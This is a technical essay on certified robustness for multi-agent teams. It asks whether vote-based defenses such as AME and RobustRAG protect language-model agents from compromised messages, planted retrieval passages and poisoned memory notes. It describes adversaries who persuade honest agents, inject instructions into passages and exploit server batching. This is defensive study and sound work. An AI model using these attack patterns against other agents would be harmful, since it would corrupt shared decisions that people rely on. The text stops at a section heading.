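# Which robust-communication defenses from multi-agent reinforcement learning transfer to natural-language messages

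## Messages between agents and what a robustness guarantee promises

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. In cooperative tasks, they work for a common reward. Each agent usually sees only part of the environment, so the team does better if its members can send one another messages, which in this field are normally short lists of numbers. However, a faulty sensor or an intruder may put false numbers on the channel, which can mislead the agents that act on them. Researchers have developed defenses against this, a few of which come with mathematical proofs. Teams of large language models are now vulnerable in the same way, since their members read and act on text that other members wrote. How much of the older protection applies to messages written in sentences depends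 on how each kind of team uses messages and on exactly what the proofs guarantee.

### Messages as numbers

*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) describes an early and much-cited experiment with a simulated road junction. Up to ten cars shared a 14-by-14 grid, and at each step each car either moved forward or braked. A car could see only the 3-by-3 block of cells around it, but it could send messages to every other car. A run of 40 steps failed if any two cars collided. In the best version of the system, 1.6% of runs failed, compared with 9.4% for cars with the same type of network but no messages. Even cars that could see nothing succeeded about 90% of the time by relying only on messages from the others.

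When agents learn their own messages, a message means whatever the receiver has learned to do with it. Nobody told the cars, for example, what to send. Each car's neural network computes an internal vector h, and a car with n teammates receives the average of their vectors, (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n. Training adjusts the networks together to raise the team's reward, and the vectors become useful as messages in the process. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains a related method, differentiable inter-agent learning, in which the receiver passes a gradient back to the sender. The gradient indicates how the message should have differed for the receiver to do better.

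Most such systems fit one general form. An agent has a policy π, a rule that gives probabilities for its possible actions, and it draws its action a from

a ~ π(a | o, m₁, …, mₙ),

where o is the agent's own observation and m₁ to mₙ are the messages it has received. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) has almost exactly this formula, with messages made of numbers between −1 and 1 or of single bits.

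When an agent averages its teammates' messages, a single attacker can move the result as far as it likes. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that moves according to the average of the coordinates its teammates report. If nine teammates all report position 10, the average is 10. If one of them reports 1,000 instead, the average is 120, and a larger number would move it further. According to the survey *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most existing methods assume a reliable channel.

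### Messages as text

The usual pattern for language models goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Several copies of a model first answer a question separately. The system then pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asks for an updated response, and it may repeat this for further rounds. In one example, the agents had to count the gems in a treasure chest, and the correct total was 595. One agent first answered 225 and another answered 595. After reading the other solution, the first agent corrected its count of rubies but made a new mistake with the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 in the next round. On arithmetic problems, three agents debating for two rounds reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for one agent and 69.0% for a plain majority vote. The models are old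 by now, but people still use the protocol and still draw on Du and colleagues' passing observation that the models were rather "agreeable" towards the opinions of others.

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this process. At each round, an agent's context consists of the task, its own instructions, and all the earlier messages and decisions it can see. The language model uses that context to generate a new message and a current decision. A trained policy similarly maps an agent's own information and the messages it receives to a decision. Any defense that treats the policy as a black box and only chooses which messages to give it can therefore at least be attempted with a language model as the policy.

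The messages themselves differ a good deal, though. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes learned messages in reinforcement learning as continuous, hard to interpret, and tied to one environment and one reward, whereas language-model agents start with a language they already have from pretraining. Text helps a defender because a person can read and check it. It also makes defense harder, because two sentences have no average and there is no obvious way to say that one sentence is 0.05 away from another. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys newer work in which language-model teams skip text and pass internal vectors directly. Those teams can use vector arithmetic, but people cannot read their messages.

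### The release decision

I will use the same example for every defense. An agent has to approve a software release or hold it. Nine other agents have each tested the build, and each sends a short report. The rollback does not work, so the old version cannot be restored if the new one has problems, and the right decision is to hold. Seven agents honestly report the fault. An adversary controls the other two reports, and the deciding agent does not know which two. If n is the number of messages received and c is the number compromised, then n = 9 and c = 2.

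The release example fits the threat model of Sun and colleagues, in which an attacker may know the victim's policy and may change up to c messages in any way at every step. They assume only that c is less than n/2, which would allow up to four compromised reports in the example. Some such limit is unavoidable, because if five of the nine reports agreed on a lie, a rule that gives all senders equal weight would give no reason to prefer the other four. The example also relies on redundancy, because all nine agents tested the same thing. If only one of them had tried the rollback, a defense that discounts small minorities would tend to discount the only report based on that test.

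An adversary can gain control of a message in several ways. Sun and colleagues consider an attacker who intrudes on the communication channel, or who hacks an agent and alters its messages before they are sent. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, also consider agents supplied by untrusted third parties and teams that different organisations run jointly, and they let the malicious agents collude. The receiver sees the same thing in each case, so "compromised sender" can stand for any agent whose messages an adversary controls.

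In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of a Byzantine agent from distributed computing, where it is an agent that may behave arbitrarily and may tell different things to different receivers. They also count as Byzantine an agent that follows the protocol faithfully but is wrong, because the other agents cannot tell its errors from an attack. A tester that misread its log therefore counts toward the allowance c, even though no one has attacked it. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures the effect of such errors. Giving one agent in a three-agent debate a false passage to read lowered accuracy on one question set by 4 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model, and giving all three false passages lowered it by 17 to 23.

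The phrase "c of n" also assumes a fixed list of senders. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of language-model teams, that agents in some deployed systems can create more agents during a run. If two of nine testers are compromised and each starts ten copies of itself, 22 of the 29 agents are now compromised. Yang and colleagues also distinguish an adversary who controls member agents from one who controls shared infrastructure such as the message router. Someone who controls the router can rewrite all nine reports, so no defense built for c = 2 applies.

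### Altering a message and replacing it

Much of the research on attacks against neural networks assumes an attacker who can change an input only slightly. When the message is a list of numbers, this limit is easy to define. For example, no entry may change by more than 0.05, or the straight-line distance between the old and new vectors must stay below some limit ε. The attacker in Sun and colleagues' model has no such limit and can replace the whole message. One reason they give for preferring this stronger attacker is that changing a single word in a sentence produces a large distance in the usual numerical measures.

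Suppose one of the honest testers writes:

"The rollback test failed on the release build, so hold the release."

Another honest tester might put the same finding this way:

"I couldn't get the old version back after installing this. Please wait."

A compromised sender might write:

"The rollback test passed on the release build, so approve the release."

The false report is dangerous, but it differs from the first honest report in only two of twelve words. Measured by wording, it is a smaller change than the harmless paraphrase, which shares almost no words with that honest report.

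Embeddings exist partly to deal with this. An embedding is a vector that a model computes from a text, usually with hundreds of entries or more, in such a way that texts with similar content lie close together. (Liu uses the word for the vector of a single token, a word or piece of a word, inside a language model; in the defenses that compare messages it stands for a whole text.) The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

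cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the made-up vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. A good embedding should bring the paraphrase much closer to the first honest report than a comparison of words would. It offers less protection against the false report, which concerns the same test on the same build and may well end up close to the honest one too. The cosine depends on the two texts alone, while the truth of the report depends on the software.

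### What a certificate promises

A defense that passes tests against known attacks may still fail against a new one. For example, Ju and colleagues trained a language model to mislead debates from inside, and it remained effective against existing Byzantine-type defenses. A certificate is meant to close this gap. It is a proof that a stated property of the output holds for every attack within a stated limit, including attacks no one has thought of yet. Its value therefore depends on which property and limit are stated.

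A count-based guarantee assumes a limit on how many messages are compromised, but not on what they contain. Let m be the list of n messages as the senders would have written them. The guarantee covers every list m′ that differs from m in at most c places. Sun and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind for their Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), which makes many decisions, each from a small subset of the messages, and takes their majority or median. When the agent chooses between discrete actions, such as approving or holding, it checks a condition on the votes as it runs. If the condition holds, the agent's action is one that some subset of only honest messages would have produced, whether or not the messages are numbers.

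In its simplest form, a distance-based guarantee covers every m′ in which each message stays within a distance ε of the original, and ensures that the decision will not change or will change only by a bounded amount. One way to obtain such a guarantee is through a Lipschitz bound, a limit L on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Applying this to text requires choosing how to measure distance. If distance is the number of changed words, a limit of two already allows the false rollback report, and a limit of one assumes that the attacker will make smaller changes than it could.

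The distance can also apply to the output. Wang and colleagues let malicious agents write anything, giving them the same freedom as the attacker in Sun and colleagues' model. Their defense, SecMAS, picks the response whose embedding is most similar to those of a sufficiently large group of the others. For attacks that aim only at a wrong answer, they derive a lower bound on the semantic similarity between the selected response and the correct one. This guarantee is useful only to the extent that semantic similarity indicates whether the answer is right.

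### Three tests for transfer

A defense might transfer to language models in three senses: its algorithm may still run when the messages are text, the assumptions of its proof may still hold, and the property it proves may still be worth having. The algorithm can run on text even when the assumptions fail and the property is no longer worth having.

An old distance-based defense can run on the embeddings of the nine release reports, since embeddings are vectors. However, its proof assumes that a compromised vector stays within ε of the honest one, and an adversary who writes the whole report has no reason to stay that close. A guarantee in the style of SecMAS avoids this problem because it does not restrict what the malicious agents write. But a guarantee of, say, at least 0.9 similarity to the correct answer would permit either "approve the release" or "hold the release" if their similarity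 to each other were above 0.9.

The assumptions behind count-based guarantees hold up better, but the guarantees' value depends on how the agent behaves when every message is honest. Sun and colleagues regard the actions that honest subsets produce as good because a well-trained policy tends to take them when nobody is attacking. A language model that has been prompted but not trained for this decision may approve a faulty release after reading two honest reports, in which case the certificate also allows approval.

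Several rounds of discussion make this worse. In a debate, an attacker's message can make an honest agent's next report false, because each agent rewrites its answer after reading everyone else's. This doesn't happen in Sun and colleagues' two main test environments, where the agents send one another what they have observed. If the testers read one another's reports before the deciding agent does, and the two compromised testers persuade three honest ones, five of the nine final reports recommend approval. The adversary still controls only two senders, so a proof for c = 2 still applies to the last step. But that proof protects the decision against two altered messages by assuming that the other seven can be trusted, and three of them are now wrong.

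## Voting over subsets of messages

The Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), a voting defense, is a promising candidate for text because its proof depends on the number of messages, not their content. The agent does not need to identify which messages are false.

### How the vote works

Sun and colleagues first train the policy on incomplete information, without an adversary. At each step the agent receives n messages, but its policy sees only a random k-sample of them, so it learns to act on any k messages.

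When the agent is in use, it runs this one policy on every possible k-sample. There are C(n, k) of them, the number of ways to choose k items from n. With nine release reports and k = 2, the agent makes 36 trial decisions, one for each pair of reports. If it chooses from a list of actions, it takes the one with the most votes. If the action consists of numbers, such as the two components of an acceleration, it takes the median of each number separately.

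A compromised report can only affect the pairs that include it. Of the 36 pairs, 21 consist of two honest reports and 15 contain at least one compromised report. The adversary can influence those 15 votes and no others, whatever it writes. In general, the number of votes it can touch is

u = C(n, k) − C(n − c, k).

For n = 9 and c = 2, the numbers are:

| k | All k-samples | Wholly honest | Touched (u) | Votes needed for the certificate |
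|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 36 | 21 | 15 | 16 |
| 3 | 84 | 35 | 49 | 50 |

When the agent chooses between discrete actions, the winning action is certified if it has more than u votes. At most u of those votes can come from k-samples with a compromised message, so at least one came from a wholly honest k-sample. The policy therefore chooses the winning action on some set of honest messages alone. To check whether the action has more than u votes, the agent has to assume a value for c.

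In the release example, suppose that every honest pair leads the agent to hold and that the adversary wins all the remaining pairs. Hold then wins by 21 votes to 15. With k = 3, the adversary would win by 49 to 35, even though all seven honest testers reported the fault. The certificate would not apply, because it requires more than 49 votes and the winning action has exactly 49.

For numeric actions, the condition is that wholly honest k-samples make up more than half of the total:

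C(n − c, k) > ½ C(n, k).

This holds for k = 1 and k = 2 in the table but fails for k = 3, where 35 is less than half of 84. The k = 2 case shows why it is enough. The median of the 36 trial values of one number lies midway between the 18th and 19th smallest. If the 19th were larger than every value from an honest pair, the 18 values from the 19th upwards would all come from pairs with a compromised report, but there are only 15 such pairs. By the same argument, the 18th cannot be smaller than every honest value. The median must therefore lie between the smallest and largest values from honest pairs.

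In Sun and colleagues' example of a car, if some honest messages suggest driving at 40 mph and others at 50, then 45 should be safe too. But if half of the honest pairs suggest steering left around an obstacle and half suggest steering right, the median may steer straight into it. Taking the median of each number separately can also combine a speed from one k-sample with a direction from another.

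The paper extends both certificates to the total reward over a whole run. For discrete actions, if the conditions hold at every step, the reward under attack is no lower than the worst reward the policy could get from random k-samples with no attack. For numeric actions, the reward may fall below the policy's normal value by at most

(ε_R + γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ).

Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the honest range, and ε_P is the largest total difference in the probabilities of what happens next. V_max is the largest possible value, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future reward counts. This bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, and ε_P = 0.01, the bound on the loss is 99% of V_max even if ε_R is zero.

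### What the certificate leaves open

An agent with only two options always passes the check at k = 1 or k = 2. One option must get at least half of the votes, which at k = 2 means at least 18, and the check requires only 16. The certificate therefore always applies to the release decision, which is a reason to be suspicious of how much it guarantees.

Suppose that without an attack, 32 pairs of reports would lead the agent to hold and four would lead it to approve, because the model misreads those four. The adversary then takes over two reports that appear in none of those four pairs, and makes all 15 pairs containing either report lead to approval. Approve now wins by 19 to 17. The certificate is correct, since some pairs of honest reports do support approval, but the attack has reversed the decision.

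The same count shows how often the policy has to be right. Hold is certain to win if more than half of all k-samples are honest and vote for it. At k = 2 this takes 19 of the 21 honest pairs, so the policy can make two mistakes. At k = 1 it takes five of the seven honest reports, which also allows two mistakes, but out of far fewer decisions. If the adversary won every sample containing one of its messages, a policy that misreads one honest input in five would usually be safe at k = 1 and usually unsafe at k = 2.

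A stronger guarantee would be that the attack did not change the winner at all. Sun and colleagues do not prove this for AME, but a sufficient condition follows from their count. An attack changes at most u votes, and each change reduces the lead by at most 2, by moving a vote from the leading option to a rival. The winner therefore stays the same if its lead is more than 2u. For the nine reports, this requires a vote of at least 7 to 2 at k = 1, or 34 to 2 at k = 2. At k = 3 the condition cannot be met, because the lead would have to exceed 98 and there are only 84 votes.

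Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, had already proved the equivalent condition for image classifiers that see only a random selection of pixels. They write the number of touched votes as a proportion, Δ = u / C(n, k), and require the winner to lead by more than 2Δ. Their classifier estimates the vote from random samples of pixels, so their certificate holds only with high probability. AME can count every k-sample when n is small.

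The agent can apply the 2u test to the votes it sees. The messages it received differ from the honest ones in at most c places, so the argument also works in reverse. At k = 1, seven honest reports against two false ones give the 7 to 2 vote that the test requires. At k = 2, a vote of 21 to 15 falls far short. The vote could reach 34 to 2 only if the model chose hold in nearly all of the 14 pairs that combine an honest report with a false one. Larger k-samples let a language model compare more messages, but they help with this stronger guarantee only if the model usually follows the honest report.

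### What happened in the experiments

Sun and colleagues ran their main tests in two simulated environments. In FoodCollector, nine agents with six short-range sensors each look for food of their own colour and avoid poison. When an agent sees food of another agent's colour, it sends an eight-number message containing its own position and the relative distance to the food. In InventoryManager, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers, who each order from a randomly selected distributor at every step. The distributors share the demand they have seen and lose reward when their stock does not match demand. Each agent receives eight messages in FoodCollector and nine in InventoryManager. Sun and colleagues set k = 2 in both, the largest value that satisfies the median condition for c = 2.

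The experiments compared AME with an undefended policy and with adversarial training, in which the policy and an attacker take turns learning against each other. Some attackers followed simple rules. In FoodCollector they sent random extreme values, and in InventoryManager they shuffled the demand figures or reported the most popular product as the least popular. The strongest attackers used reinforcement learning to find the messages that most reduced the victim's reward.

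The undefended and adversarially trained agents lost much of their reward under attack, and under the learned attackers they sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages. AME's reward with one or two compromised senders stayed close to its reward with none. AME also did better than the other two methods with three compromised senders, more than the proof covers at k = 2. These results are averages over five training runs.

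Another test makes it less clear how much of the benefit came from the vote. The agent can draw D of the k-samples at random instead of using all of them, and Sun and colleagues tried values down to D = 1. With D = 1 there is no vote, because the agent acts on just two random messages. In FoodCollector, this agent still did much better under attack than the undefended one. With eight messages and two compromised, a random pair contains no compromised message 54% of the time, so reading fewer messages already removes a good part of the danger. Using more k-samples did raise the reward under attack, however. Larger values of k raised the reward when there was no attack, as expected, since the policy sees more messages.

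### Which assumptions survive in text

AME's algorithm runs on text with hardly any changes. For the release decision, a program would give a language model two of the nine reports, ask it to answer "approve" or "hold", repeat this for all 36 pairs and count the answers. For numeric outputs, such as the percentage of users who should get the release first, the program would take the median. If the agent has to answer in its own words, the program first needs a way to decide which answers count as the same vote.

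The proof allows for a persuasive message because it counts every k-sample that contains a compromised message as lost. This assumption is cautious but not extreme. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) describes experiments with five receiving models on five benchmarks that varied only the message from an earlier agent. A single wrong message overrode up to 32% of the answers that the receiver would otherwise have got right. In 94% of the audited cases, the receiver moved towards the specific wrong answer in the message.

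The 36 model calls have to be independent. If the model can write to a shared memory or use tools, a false report in one call might lead it to leave instructions that another call reads. The adversary would then influence more than u votes. Each call needs to start from the same clean context and do nothing except return its vote.

Shared infrastructure can also raise c. If three of the nine testers copy their results from a log server that an attacker controls, c is 3. At k = 2, only 15 of the 36 pairs contain only honest messages, so the median condition fails. This count excludes honest testers whom a compromised tester persuaded in an earlier round.

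### Whether the model repeats itself

Sun and colleagues' definition of honest actions assumes that the policy always gives the same answer to the same k-sample, but language models often do not. The basic certificate still partly holds, because an action with more than u votes must have received at least one from an honest k-sample in that run. But a model that approves a faulty build once in fifty runs can cast that vote by chance. The 2u test is more sensitive to this randomness because it compares the actual vote with the vote that would have occurred without the attack. If honest k-samples can change their votes by chance between the two, u no longer limits the difference.

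The usual remedy is to set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose its most probable next token, but this doesn't guarantee identical answers. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches, whose size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This slightly changes the rounding, which can change the model's choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these variations matter most for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. A model should therefore vote consistently if it is confident about the rollback fault, but may not if it is undecided.

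In principle, an attacker could exploit this with a very long false report, which can change how the server pads and processes the honest prompts if all 36 prompts share a batch. The effect would be small, and no source here demonstrates such an attack, but the proof assumes that the adversary cannot affect honest k-samples. An operator who runs the model on its own hardware can prevent this. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a method that fixes the batch size and layout so that a protected request gives exactly the same output each time. Thinking Machines Lab instead used calculations that do not depend on the batch, and got identical texts in all 1,000 runs. According to *GYROval*, settings that enforce repeatable outputs slow a server down by roughly a third, and hosted services do not currently guarantee repeatability.

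### When each message holds a different fact

AME needs the honest messages to contain overlapping information. Sun and colleagues assume that they usually do, which suits their environments well. In InventoryManager, for instance, the distributors all see orders from the same population of buyers. But language-model teams often divide the work so that each agent finds out something different, and leaving out messages can lose the answer even when no agent is lying.

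Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents must choose between North Hill, East Town and West City. All of them know that hotels in West City are ready, that East Town offers shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others do not:

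- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

North Hill is the right choice because it still has a driveway, while the bridge is about to flood and the tunnel is unsafe. Ruling out West City requires both the river and dam facts, and ruling out East Town requires both the truck and fire facts. Suppose a fifth agent knows the shared facts and receives these four as messages. No set of three messages contains both pairs, so any sample of k messages with k below 4 leaves at least one wrong town looking safe. If one sender might be compromised, AME has to use k = 1 to satisfy the median condition. Each trial decision then rests on a single private fact, and the vote will probably favour one of the wrong towns. If that town wins with two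 or more votes, the certificate will still be correct, because it only guarantees that an honest message supports the choice.

Li and colleagues found that models do badly with such partial information. In three tasks of this kind, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion, when each had only one private fact, and 73.3% of the time with all the facts. Across 15 models and all 65 tasks, accuracy before discussion was between 8% and 22%, while most of the stronger models exceeded 80% with complete information. Newer and better models than GPT-4.1 would still lack the missing facts.

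If only one agent tested the rollback, its report also could not win the vote. At k = 2 the report would appear in eight of the 36 pairs, which is too few even if it convinced the model every time. *SafeRoute-MAS* (2026), which trains a filter to decide whether to remove a message from a committee's discussion, warns against dropping useful minority evidence just because it disagrees with the majority.

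Overlap may be scarcer than the release example suggests. A simple majority vote needs at least three independent sources to withstand one compromised source. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, counted independent sources in public records. Of 70,966 people and organisations on sanctions lists, only about 15% were listed by three or more issuing authorities, and roughly three-quarters by just one. None of the 450 software packages they examined had three independent sources for its origin. These are upper estimates, since some sources that look separate may share an origin. The designers of a group of agents can have several agents check the same thing, but this duplicates work.

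Pandey and colleagues also point out that two sources can be enough if the agent is allowed to refuse to act. If it acts only when both agree, a single compromised source can force a refusal but cannot make it accept a wrong value. Refusal would suit the release decision, where it means holding the release until a person has looked at it, but it would suit a car in moving traffic much less.

### Partial input and the number of calls

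A language model has usually had no training on random k-samples of this team's reports. The policy in AME, by contrast, learned over many thousands of training steps how to act on two messages, and Levine and Feizi trained their classifier on images with most of the pixels missing. A general-purpose model may be able to judge a build from two reports, but it might also take a missing rollback report as a sign that the rollback works.

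The operator can at least measure this before the system goes into use, by collecting past cases in which all the reports were honest, running the model on every pair, and counting how often it decides correctly. At k = 2, the model needs at least 19 correct votes from any seven reports that might remain after an attack. If it often falls short, k = 1 or a prompt that says what is missing may work better. The test result applies only to similar cases, whereas the proof applies to any attack within its limit, so the protection as a whole is no stronger than the test. All the votes also come from the same model, so if it consistently misunderstands a certain error message, it will do so in every k-sample that includes the message, and voting will not correct the mistake.

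The amount of computation is a more ordinary obstacle. The FoodCollector policy is a small network with two layers of 64 units, so running it 36 times takes little compute. For a language model, each run is a separate call that repeats the instructions. At k = 2 every report appears in eight prompts, so the model reads eight times as much report text as it would in a single prompt with all nine. Running the calls in parallel limits the delay but does not reduce the total computation. With 29 messages and three compromised senders, the largest permitted k is 5, which would take 118,755 calls.

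Drawing D random k-samples takes fewer calls than using all of them, but the guarantee is no longer certain. If two of nine reports are compromised, the probability that most of nine random pairs are wholly honest is about 72%. This is Sun and colleagues' bound for numeric actions, and it also works for a choice between two options. Nine calls at k = 1 would cover all the k-samples and keep the full guarantee, so k = 1 seems the sensible starting point for language models whenever a single report contains enough to decide on.

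### The closest existing system

Non-exhaustive searches of preprints found no direct application of AME to teams of language-model agents. Wang and colleagues' proposed defense also relies on agreement among a large enough subset, but it compares finished responses and does not rerun a model on subsets of messages. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025) offers a certificate for language-model teams, but obtains it by adding random noise to numeric states.

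The most closely related defense, *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), protects the memory of an assistant that stores notes from earlier conversations and retrieves them to answer later questions. A legitimate user can plant a false note, such as one that misstates how much can be spent without approval. SMSR retrieves 20 notes, draws five of them at random, asks the model for an answer, and repeats this five times with new draws. A judge model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label wins.

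If one of the 20 notes is false, a draw of five notes includes it a quarter of the time. The malicious answer can win only if at least three of the five draws include the false note, which happens 10.4% of the time. In 450 trials across 15 scenarios, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with over 90% in a smaller test without the defense. The assistant's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%, which suggests that an untrained model can cope with partial input when the notes are simple statements of company policy.

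The protection weakens quickly as the number of false notes grows, with the bound rising to 40.2% for two and 68.4% for three. With only 11 notes, one of them false, the bound is 41.5%, and the attack succeeded 37.8% of the time. Sharma also tested a defense with no certificate, which compares the model's answers with and without memory, and the attack succeeded against it 3.8% of the time. SMSR is a single-author preprint and has only been tested on one invented company, but it does show the counting argument working on text that an adversary wrote to be believed. Its judge is harder to use in a deployed agent, which has no list of correct and malicious answers to compare with and would have to group answers by what they claim.

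## Turning free-text answers into votes

Voting needs a rule for which answers count as the same. The rule is easy to write when the only options are "approve" and "hold", but harder when agents answer in sentences. If two agents are asked to name the highest mountain, one might write "Mount Everest" and the other "Everest is the highest". A program that compares the text character by character treats these as different answers with one vote each.

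An attacker can exploit a vote that treats answers as the same only when their wording matches. Suppose seven honest testers each explain in their own words why the release should wait, while two compromised testers both send "Approve the release." Approval then gets two votes and every other answer gets one.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a defense called RobustRAG. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection such as the web for passages about a question, and a language model uses them to answer it. Here the passages correspond to messages, and a false page that an attacker has planted in the results corresponds to a compromised sender. So n is the number of passages, c is the number planted, and k is the number in each group that the model reads together.

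### Isolate, then aggregate

RobustRAG splits the passages into disjoint groups and asks the model to answer from each group separately, or to reply "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant. It then combines the answers. Xiang and colleagues call this isolate-then-aggregate. AME also isolates messages, but its k-samples overlap. With ten messages and k = 2, AME makes 45 calls and RobustRAG makes five. One planted passage affects a fifth of the answers either way. Disjoint groups can separate two facts that only make sense together, whereas AME puts every pair together once. The main RobustRAG experiments used k = 1.

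Keyword aggregation is one of two ways to combine free-text answers. It collects the nouns, names, numbers, adjectives and adverbs from each answer, along with phrases made of them. "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" both add one to the count for "Everest". Each keyword counts once per answer, so a passage that repeats "Fuji" a hundred times adds only one to the count for "Fuji". The program drops the rare keywords and gives the rest to the model in alphabetical order, with the original question but no passages.

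A keyword survives if its count is at least

min(αN, β),

where N is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α = 0.2 and β = 3, so with ten answers a keyword has to appear in two of them.

Decoding aggregation combines the model's outputs token by token, as the answer is written. At each step, the program runs the model on each passage separately to get a probability for every possible next token. It adds up these probabilities across passages and appends the token with the highest total to a shared answer, from which all the runs continue. If "Mount" has the highest total at the first step, a run that would have begun with "Everest" has to continue from "Mount", and will probably rank "Everest" highest next.

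Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, a planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the top two totals differ by no more than a margin η, the program instead uses the token the model would choose without any passages. The method needs access to token probabilities. Xiang and colleagues did not run it on GPT-3.5 because it would have taken too many calls.

### Computing the worst case

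The certificate is a lower bound on the quality of the answer. Let M(r, a) be a score that compares a response r with the reference answer a. In the question-answering tests it is 1 if the response contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. If R is the set of all responses that RobustRAG could give when the attacker plants c passages, the certified score for that question is

τ = min M(r, a) over all r in R.

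The attacker can choose from infinitely many texts, so the proof has to show that they lead to a limited set of responses.

Multiple-choice answers are simple to turn into votes. Suppose the search returns ten passages, one of them planted (k = 1). The planted passage pushes out the lowest-ranked honest result, leaving nine honest votes. If the leading option is ahead by more than one vote among those nine, the planted passage cannot change the winner.

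For keywords, take the mountain question with the same ten passages. One of the nine honest passages produces "I don't know". Of the other eight answers, seven contain "Everest", one of which also gives the Nepali name "Sagarmatha", and the eighth says "K2". If the planted passage produces an answer too, N is 9 and the threshold is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. Leaving aside common words such as "mountain", the keywords fall into three groups:

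- "Everest" has a count of 7 and always stays.
- "Fuji" appears in no honest answer, so the attacker can raise its count only to 1, and it always drops out.
- "Sagarmatha" and "K2" each have a count of 1, and the attacker can save either by repeating it.

The four possible keyword lists are therefore "Everest" alone, "Everest" with "Sagarmatha", "Everest" with "K2", and all three together. The certification program gives each list to the model. τ is 1 if all four responses contain "Everest" and 0 if even one contains only "K2". When more than 15 keywords are in doubt, the program records a score of 0 because there are too many lists to try.

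The example depends on having enough honest answers. If only four honest passages had produced an answer, the threshold would be 0.2 × 5 = 1, and "Fuji" would survive. The attacker could then insert any word, and no finite set of lists would cover every case. The certification procedure as printed includes only words from honest answers, so an implementation needs a separate check for this case.

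For decoding aggregation, the program checks one token at a time. Let δ be the gap between the two highest totals from the honest passages. If δ is greater than η + c, the leading token is certain to be chosen. With η = 0 and one planted passage (c = 1), totals of 6.5 for "Everest" and 0.9 for "K2" meet this condition. At these settings, certification fails if any token in the answer has a gap of 1 or less. A larger η creates cases in which the attacker can choose between the leading token and the one the model would write without passages. In those cases, the program follows both branches and scores every complete answer that results.

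Both procedures need the honest passages and the correct answer, so they can measure the defense in advance but, unlike AME's vote count, cannot check a live decision. A live agent still has a weaker guarantee that any keyword with a count above c appeared in at least one honest answer.

### What RobustRAG achieved

Xiang and colleagues tested three models on 100 current-events questions from RealtimeQA. The percentages below are for tests with ten passages, and the certified columns cover the case where one of the ten is planted. The free-text results use keyword aggregation.

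| Model | Multiple choice, no attack | Multiple choice, certified | Free text, no attack | Free text, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 38.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 78.0 | 69.0 | 64.0 | 34.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.4 | 69.6 | 56.4 | 37.8 |

With RobustRAG, Mistral-7B's accuracy on the free-text questions rose from 69% to 71%, but GPT-3.5's fell from 65.4% to 56.4%. RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. The slowdown was less than tenfold because each call reads only one passage.

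The researchers also tested two actual attacks. One inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, and the other inserted a false passage written by GPT-4. The attacks' success rate reached over 90% against undefended models, and RobustRAG cut it to about 10%. Under either attack, Mistral-7B with keyword aggregation still answered 72% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, far above the certified 38%, which covers any passage an attacker could insert.

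The certified figures in the table assume that the planted passage pushes out the lowest-ranked one. A compromised agent instead replaces its own message, which might have been the most useful of the ten, so results that let the attacker replace any passage are the better guide for teams of agents. Under that condition, Xiang and colleagues found that the certified accuracy of Mistral-7B fell from 38% to 28% with keyword aggregation, from 37% to 23% with decoding aggregation, and from 71% to 59% for multiple choice.

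The models date from 2022 and 2023, so these percentages are historical, but the limit on c still applies. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) describes a newer test in which a model made one forecast from each news article and one with no article, and a program took the median. One planted article shifted the forecast probability by only 0.028. Five planted articles shifted it by 0.132, because they produced five of the roughly seven forecasts and so controlled the median.

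### Fixed options

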